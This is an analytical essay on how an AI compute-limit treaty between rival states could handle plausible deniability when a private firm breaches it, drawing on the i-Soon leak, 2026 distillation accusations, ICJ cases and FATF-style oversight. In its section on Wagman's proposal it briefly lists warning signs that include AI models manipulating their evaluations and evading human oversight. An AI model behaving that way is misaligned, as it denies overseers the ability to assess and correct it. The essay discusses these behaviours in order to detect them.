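Eight years later, a leak showed how one contractor worked with the state. On 16 February 2024, an unknown person began posting to GitHub internal files from i-Soon, a hacking company founded in Shanghai. The files included marketing documents and thousands of chat messages between staff and clients, according to SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*. *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* (Bajak and Kang, 2024) reported that i-Soon's website had listed the Ministry of Public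 Security, 11 provincial-level security bureaus and about 40 city police departments as clients. Two employees confirmed the leak.

The relationship between the government and its contractors looked more like a market than a chain of command. Contractors competed for government work, and one of them, i-Soon, earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. After an employee hacked a university that was not on the target list, a supervisor dismissed it in a chat as an accident.

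In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. The Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of two ministries and billed them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. i-Soon carried out some of the hacks at a ministry's direct request. In other cases, it chose the victim itself and then tried to sell the data to the government.

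A hack that a bureau requested would legally count as China's act, because the bureau had given an instruction. A hack that i-Soon carried out on its own initiative probably would not, even if the police bought the results. An investigator who had proved that i-Soon worked for the state would still have to determine whether a bureau had requested each hack.

Leaks also need careful reading. SentinelOne initially considered the files' authenticity undecided. It named NATO among i-Soon's apparent victims, but Bajak and Kang reported no sign of a successful hack of any NATO country. The files also provide little evidence about whether China kept its 2015 promise, because i-Soon mostly spied on governments and dissidents.

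The i-Soon case shows that outsiders can sometimes get proof of a government's role, but in this case they got it by luck and years late. i-Soon also sold to dozens of customers, which required brochures, price lists and other records. Firm X would have only one customer for its forbidden run and no need to advertise, so it would leave fewer such records.

### The 2026 accusations of model copying

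On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation about AI companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but the agencies allege that these companies used it on a huge scale and broke the American companies' terms of use.

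According to the agencies, the six companies extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) through millions of requests, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' regional restrictions. The agencies also name the models involved, alleging for example that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The agencies' charge against the Chinese state is that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They make this claim twice, in slightly different words, and give no reason for believing it either time.

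This imbalance is expected. The requests arrived at American companies' servers, so the companies could study accounts, payments and patterns of use. Evidence of what officials in Beijing knew would be in Beijing. The agencies may have such evidence and be keeping it secret, or they may have assumed that a government so involved in its AI industry must have known.

Even the detailed part contains an apparent mistake. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until the end of September 2025. This does not undermine the whole accusation. Readers could spot the apparent mistake only because the agencies published names and dates, and have no way to check the claim about the government.

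China rejected the accusation as "groundless", according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. That reply leaves unclear whether Beijing denies the copying, denies knowing about it, or both.

If the agencies are right that Beijing was aware of the copying, the case resembles variant 3. Awareness alone would not make the copying China's own act. It would also fall short of "knowingly support", even if the 2015 promise still applies and covers distillation. American officials could at least rule out ignorance in future by sending Beijing the account data and asking it to investigate.

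### How much proof is enough

The proof needed depends on who has to be convinced. The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, it held that charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide, require evidence that is "fully conclusive". For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, which seems slightly less demanding.

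The Court can demand strong evidence in less serious cases too. In 1988 an American warship hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. Other mines in the same area had serial numbers matching those on known Iranian mines. In 2003 the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept that Iran was responsible.

B would probably not need the fully conclusive evidence required to prove genocide. But judges would want more proof that A secretly ordered the run and then lied about it than that A supervised X badly, because the first charge is much more serious. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain also alleged that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia in laying the mines. The Court found the evidence too weak for so grave a charge, but it was willing to infer that Albania had known about the mines. B could likewise fail to prove variant 1 and still win on variant 3 with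 the same documents, provided that A had a duty to act.

Governments do not have to meet a court's standard of proof before they accuse each other. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds to a cyberattack. A UN group that included American and Chinese experts agreed in 2015 that such accusations "should be substantiated", but only as a voluntary norm.

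States have good reasons to hold evidence back. When the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, it said it could not share everything because it had to protect "sensitive sources and methods". If B published a minister's intercepted call to X, A would learn which phone was insecure, and B might miss the next violation. If the source were a person, publication could get that person killed. B could show the evidence privately to A or to a few friendly governments, but nobody else would have much reason to believe B's accusation.

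Sometimes the accused state holds the proof. Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to make Serbia hand over the unredacted minutes of its Supreme Defence Council. The Court declined and apparently drew no conclusion from Serbia's redactions.

A and B could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on which records each government must keep. The records could cover each government's official contacts with frontier developers about large runs, and any payments, chips and electricity it provides to them. If A could not produce its records after a forbidden run, the treaty could require a presumption that A had supported the run. This would sometimes be unfair to a government that was only disorganized, and the records would not include secret conversations. But the presumption would give A a reason to keep good records, and B could win the dispute without exposing a spy.

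### Can outsiders get the proof?

Outsiders can sometimes get proof that a government directed a company, so premise 4 of the deniability argument, that they cannot, is false as a general rule. Leaked files revealed i-Soon's state clients, and prosecutors have named individual officers. Hiding an order in a private company is also risky, because its executives may have interests of their own.

But the premise is close to right about what B can count on. Proof tends to emerge by accident, after several years, and often in a form the accused government can dismiss. A training run takes a few months, so X's model would probably be obsolete by the time someone leaked the minister's messages.

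In variant 2, even full access might reveal only that officials wanted X to succeed and did not ask how. Variant 3 is easier to prove, because B has to show only that a warning reached someone in the government, and a formal notice from B would be enough.

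## How a breach is judged and answered

When state B has to respond, it will seldom have proof that state A steered Firm X. Its options then depend on who has the power to rule that A broke the treaty, and on which responses the law allows before a ruling.

### Who decides that a state broke an agreement

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, each state judges for itself whether another has broken it. In 1978 France refused to let Pan Am, a private American airline, move passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States decided that this broke the two countries' air services agreement and ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal later found that France had broken the agreement and that the American response was lawful. But the International Law Commission warns that a state acting on its own assessment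 "does so at its own risk". State B can therefore respond despite state A's claim that company X was responsible, but if X acted alone and A had no duty to stop it, B's response could itself be unlawful.

Arms control treaties often create a joint commission where the parties can raise complaints privately. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow an early-warning radar. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The commission could decide nothing without Soviet agreement, and Moscow admitted the violation only in October 1989. If A and B had such a commission, A's delegates could also blame X at every meeting, but B could at least ask questions without accusing anyone publicly.

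Trade disputes go to a treaty body, and one of these has already rejected a version of the claim that the companies did it. In the dispute over Japan's requests to its chipmakers not to export below cost, Japan argued that the requests were not legally binding. The 1988 GATT panel accepted that not every government request counts, since contacts with industry range from direct orders to occasional consultations. It asked two questions:

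- Did the companies have enough incentive to follow a non-binding request?
- Did the result essentially depend on government action?

The panel answered yes to both questions. The chipmakers knew that the Japanese government had promised the United States to stop the cheap sales and had the data to identify anyone who continued. Some had kept selling below cost until the government increased its pressure in early 1987, which suggested that the pressure made them stop. The government had also told the United States about "recently-ordered production cut-backs", which made it hard to present the cut-backs as the companies' own idea.

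Raghavan (1988) reported in *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But* that the GATT's governing council adopted the ruling on 4 May 1988. Japan then promised to collect price data only after export and to abolish the committee whose forecasts producers had used to adjust their output, according to SUNS (1989).

The panel was applying a trade rule about government "measures", not the law of attribution, but A and B could write its two questions into their treaty. In variant 2, where officials hinted and helped, B would have to show that the officials gave X good reason to start the run and that X would not have started it without them, which is easier than proving effective control. The negotiators would need to exclude subsidies open to every company, because those can also be essential to a project.

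A court is the most independent judge but probably the least available. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found both actions unlawful. The diversion had taken far more than Czechoslovakia's fair share of the water. The Court applies the strict control test, so it would take A's claim about X seriously, and B would need to rely on a duty that A itself owed. The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. A ruling could also come too late, since the Danube case took four years and X's run would take one to three months.

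### What an ambiguous alarm is worth

Whoever decides, the first evidence may be only an alarm, such as power readings that look like training on chips X has declared for customer service. Suppose that B checks A's data centres in regular periods, with these invented rates:

- 5% of periods contain a violation.
- The checks catch 90% of violations.
- 5% of clean periods raise a false alarm.

Over 2,000 periods, B could expect these results:

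| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No violation | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| **Total** | **185** | **1,815** | **2,000** |

Only 90 of the 185 alarms are real, so an alarm means a violation about 49% of the time. In symbols:

*P(violation given an alarm) = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49*

The checks are fairly accurate, but there are so many more clean periods than violations that the false alarms slightly outnumber the real ones.

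B now asks A for an explanation, and A denies everything. If innocent governments always deny and guilty ones deny 95% of the time, the denial lowers the chance of a violation only from 49% to 47%. B therefore learns almost nothing from a denial, and an honest government can do little to clear itself by issuing one.

A's response is more informative. Suppose that innocent governments would open the site nine times out of ten and guilty ones only one time in five. A refusal would then raise the chance of a violation to about 88%, and an agreement to open the site would lower it to about 17%, even before an inspector arrived. An alarm from a second check with the same error rates as the first would instead raise the chance to about 94%. That figure assumes the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, so it would not apply to two power sensors that the same unusual customer job could confuse.

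The result also depends on how often B expected A to cheat before the alarm. If B expected violations in 1% of periods, the same alarm would mean a 15% chance of a violation. If B expected them in 20% of periods, the chance would be 82%. American and Chinese officials could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same alarm indicates a violation. They could agree more easily on what an alarm obliges the other side to do.

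None of these figures tells B which variant it is facing.

### Unfriendly acts, countermeasures and suspension

Unfriendly but lawful responses need the least proof. The International Law Commission gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. B could stop selling chips to X, ban its products or refuse visas to its executives without showing that anyone had broken international law.

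Governments already put pressure on each other through companies in this way. Steptoe's *China Imposes Export Bans on European Companies in Retaliation Against EU Sanctions* lists Germany's Rheinmetall and France's InPACT among the targets, although the EU, not the companies, had imposed the sanctions. But an export ban is lawful only if B has not promised to allow the trade. The GATT rule that Japan broke also prohibits most export bans, so B might have to rely on the national security exception.

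Countermeasures go further, because they would be unlawful if A had done nothing wrong. B could, for example, withhold the chip records that it owes A under the treaty. The International Law Commission's articles set these main conditions:

- A must have committed a wrongful act. X's conduct is not enough by itself.
- B must act against A, and to make A comply rather than to punish it.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights it affected.
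- B must choose measures that it can reverse, as far as possible.
- B must first call on A to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights before giving notice.
- B may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or ignore an agreed procedure for settling the dispute.

Withholding chip records is easier for B to reverse than answering X's run with an equally large run of its own, because B can hand the records over later. A matching run would look proportionate, but B's engineers would remember what they had learned even if they deleted the model. B can also continue countermeasures after X's run has ended, to make A repair the breach, perhaps by keeping X's model out of use until outside evaluators have tested it.

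B's third option is to suspend the treaty. Under article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party may suspend or end a bilateral treaty after a "material breach", meaning an unauthorized repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret run above 10^26 operations would probably qualify if A was responsible for it. But B must first notify A and normally wait at least three months, about as long as the run would take on 30,000 chips. If A objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. A and B can agree on a faster procedure in their treaty.

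Waiting too long is also risky. Under article 45 of the Convention, a state that learns of a breach and acts as if it accepts that the treaty continues may lose the right to suspend it. A government that prefers not to accuse another, as the United States did over the ring magnets in 1996, could therefore lose that right.

A denial does not prevent any of this. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the 1987 missile treaty over a new cruise missile. Russia denied the breach, but the United States suspended the treaty two months later and left it in August 2019. Leaving also ended the treaty's limits on Russian missiles. B would likewise free A from the computing limit by ending their treaty.

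The table applies the original treaty between A and B, which has no clause on companies.

| Variant | Unfriendly acts against A or X | Countermeasures against A | Suspending the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ministry ordered the run | Open | Open | Open |
| 2. Officials hinted and helped | Open | Probably only if A owed due diligence | The same, if the breach is material |
| 3. Officials knew and did nothing | Open | Only if A owed due diligence | The same, if the breach is material |
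| 4. Officials did not know | Open | Only if A owed due diligence and should have known | The same, but a material breach is harder to show |

If A had guaranteed that no forbidden run would start on its territory, B could lawfully use all three responses in every variant. Under the original treaty, B does not know which variant it faces, so it will probably choose an unfriendly act, which is lawful in all of them. A's denial therefore protects it from some responses but not from losing trade or technology.

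Unfriendly acts are a weaker threat between the United States and China because both already use so many of them. The United States cannot threaten to cut off chips that it already refuses to sell. It might get more by offering to lift a restriction if China cooperates.

### Treaty terms that make denial less useful

**A refusal to cooperate should count as a breach**, as it did for North Korea in 1993. That February, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two sites there after its measurements of plutonium did not match the country's declaration. North Korea called them military sites and refused. In April, the agency's board found the country in breach of its inspection agreement. The finding did not stop North Korea from eventually building nuclear weapons, but the board was able to reach it without proving what was at the sites.

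The AI treaty should hold A responsible for X's refusals as well as its own. Otherwise X could refuse access and A could say it had no power over a private company. B should also have only a limited number of requests, under managed access, so that A does not have to choose between breaching the treaty and exposing X's secrets whenever B wants information.

**A could be required to prove that it supervised its developers.** This seems fair because B cannot see inside A's ministries, but B might demand proof that nobody could provide. In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded a complete account of Iraq's weapons programmes. UN inspectors had supervised the destruction of much of Iraq's chemical arsenal in the early 1990s, but Iraq had secretly destroyed other chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and could not fully document that. The United States and Britain cited the gaps in their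 case for invading in March 2003, and afterwards found no stockpiles of the kind they had alleged.

State A should therefore have to prove what it did to prevent a forbidden run, but not that no such run took place. It could show the law it passed, developer X's reports, the dates of its inspections and what officials did after each warning. If it could show none of these, the treaty could presume that it failed to exercise due diligence. The missing records would be far from enough to presume that State A ordered the run.

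**The agreement should set deadlines for stopping and punishing the company.** After a credible alarm, A might have 48 hours to open the site and 72 hours to pause the training run. Three days is a small part of a run lasting one to three months, and X can save its work and resume if the alarm was false. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also limited disputes over access to a suspect site, but allowed up to 24 days.

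Punishing company X has to take longer than pausing its training run, because country A's courts may be independent of its government. A can promise to open an investigation within a month, but not to secure a conviction. It also needs a law that keeps the run paused while X challenges the order, or X could finish the model before the case ended. Some legislators will object that this lets a foreign power decide when their government must act against one of its own companies. This does reduce A's sovereignty, but less than it sounds if A's officials carry out the order and its judges decide whether X is guilty.

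**Make the responses automatic and graded.** If each step follows from an agreed event, A cannot use a denial to delay it, and B cannot quietly drop the matter to protect its trade. Using the invented rates above, the steps could be:

1. An alarm, at about 49%, obliges A to answer questions and open the site. B imposes no penalty.
2. A refusal or a second independent alarm, at about 88% or 94%, lets B withhold its own chip records.
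3. Confirmation of the run obliges A to stop it and keep the model out of use.
4. If A lets X continue anyway, B may suspend the treaty at once.

Imposing penalties after a single alarm would be a mistake, because if each period were a month, A would set off a false alarm about once every 20 months even while complying. A working version of the US-China incident channel would be a sensible place to ask the first questions.

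Automatic penalties have a mixed record. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emissions target would have to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Rather than face this penalty, Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011. The Iran nuclear agreement's penalty was harder to escape because a single participant could restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies could not block the sanctions with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but Iran, Russia and China rejected them as invalid.

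### False accusations and pretexts

The United States and China have already had a dispute over a false alarm. In the summer of 1993, American officials said a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Beijing denied it. The ship waited at sea for weeks until Saudi and American inspectors searched it at Dammam and found none of the chemicals. Washington refused to apologize or pay compensation, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

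The inspection cleared China, which a denial alone could not have done, but China got nothing for agreeing to be inspected. A fairer treaty would make B pay for a search that found nothing, and perhaps also take away one of B's remaining requests. This would discourage careless accusations, but it might also discourage B from raising reasonable suspicions that turn out to be wrong.

B might use an alarm as a pretext to hurt a commercial rival. B can already do that with unfriendly acts, which require no alarm, so the treaty would mainly give it a new excuse. Chinese officials have a broader version of this worry. A September 2026 column on Jewish World Review describes the challenge as persuading them that "AI safety is not another name for holding China back". The choice of limit could give them grounds for suspicion. If American companies had already trained models above 10^26 operations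 and Chinese companies had not, a ban on new runs above that number would preserve an American lead even if nobody made a false accusation.

### Wagman's pact without trust

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) sets out the most developed recent proposal for a pact between rivals who expect each other to cheat. Wagman is a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. He argues that Washington and Beijing need only agree that neither wants to lose control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber attacks. They can still disagree on privacy, censorship and military AI.

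Instead of a permanent speed limit, the two governments would choose warning signs in advance. If these showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Possible signs include:

- AI doing much more AI research on its own;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
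- unusual increases in the use of computing;
- methods that leave humans less able to see what AI systems are doing.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly, that compliance becomes strategically rational".

Deniability raises the penalty needed to deter cheating. If cheating is worth *G* to a government, and B catches it with probability *p*, the penalty has to exceed *G ÷ p*. With a 90% chance of detection, a penalty of about 1.1 times the gain is enough. But if B responds only when it can also prove that A's government steered X, and can do so in one in ten of the cases it detects, the penalty must be about 11 times the gain. The pact would therefore work much better if B could penalize A for the run itself, or for failing to stop it, without having to prove that A's government ordered it.

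The warning signs are harder to use than a computing limit. B might notice from outside a large increase in computing, but X would be the first to know how much research its AI was doing and would have good reason to report it cautiously. Wagman supports placing independent evaluators inside companies but notes that this does not solve the problem between rival states. The two governments would still need evidence that both could check, and a way to decide when a sign had appeared.

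In May, Wagman (2026) proposed in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that expert panels from the public and private sectors assess both states and companies. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, and the others would face escalating costs. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, and wants a wider coalition such as the G20 to add pressure.

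The model for judging a breach is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well a country supervises its banks and so does not have to prove that a government told a bank to launder money. Countries with serious weaknesses can be put on a public list, and banks elsewhere then treat their transactions with more suspicion. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper found that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. If a similar body oversaw AI commitments, a government would gain little by denying that it had directed a firm's breach, because the denial could be true and the government could still get a poor rating.

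FATF's critics doubt both its results and its fairness. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the existing compliance system ineffective. Coda Story discusses the complaint that blacklists mostly blame small and relatively poor places, although most dirty money passes through the largest and richest countries. In RUSI's *Global AML Summit Shows Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, Fatima Busra Alsancak, a former Turkish delegate, describes FATF as "both a technical and a political body".

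The complaint about small countries is the most serious one for AI, because the two countries that matter most are the hardest to punish. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for identifying who really owns companies, but it has never put the United States or China on a list. An AI body could probably persuade a smaller country to supervise the data centres that X rents there. To pressure Washington or Beijing, the other members would have to be willing to lose access to American or Chinese models and chips.
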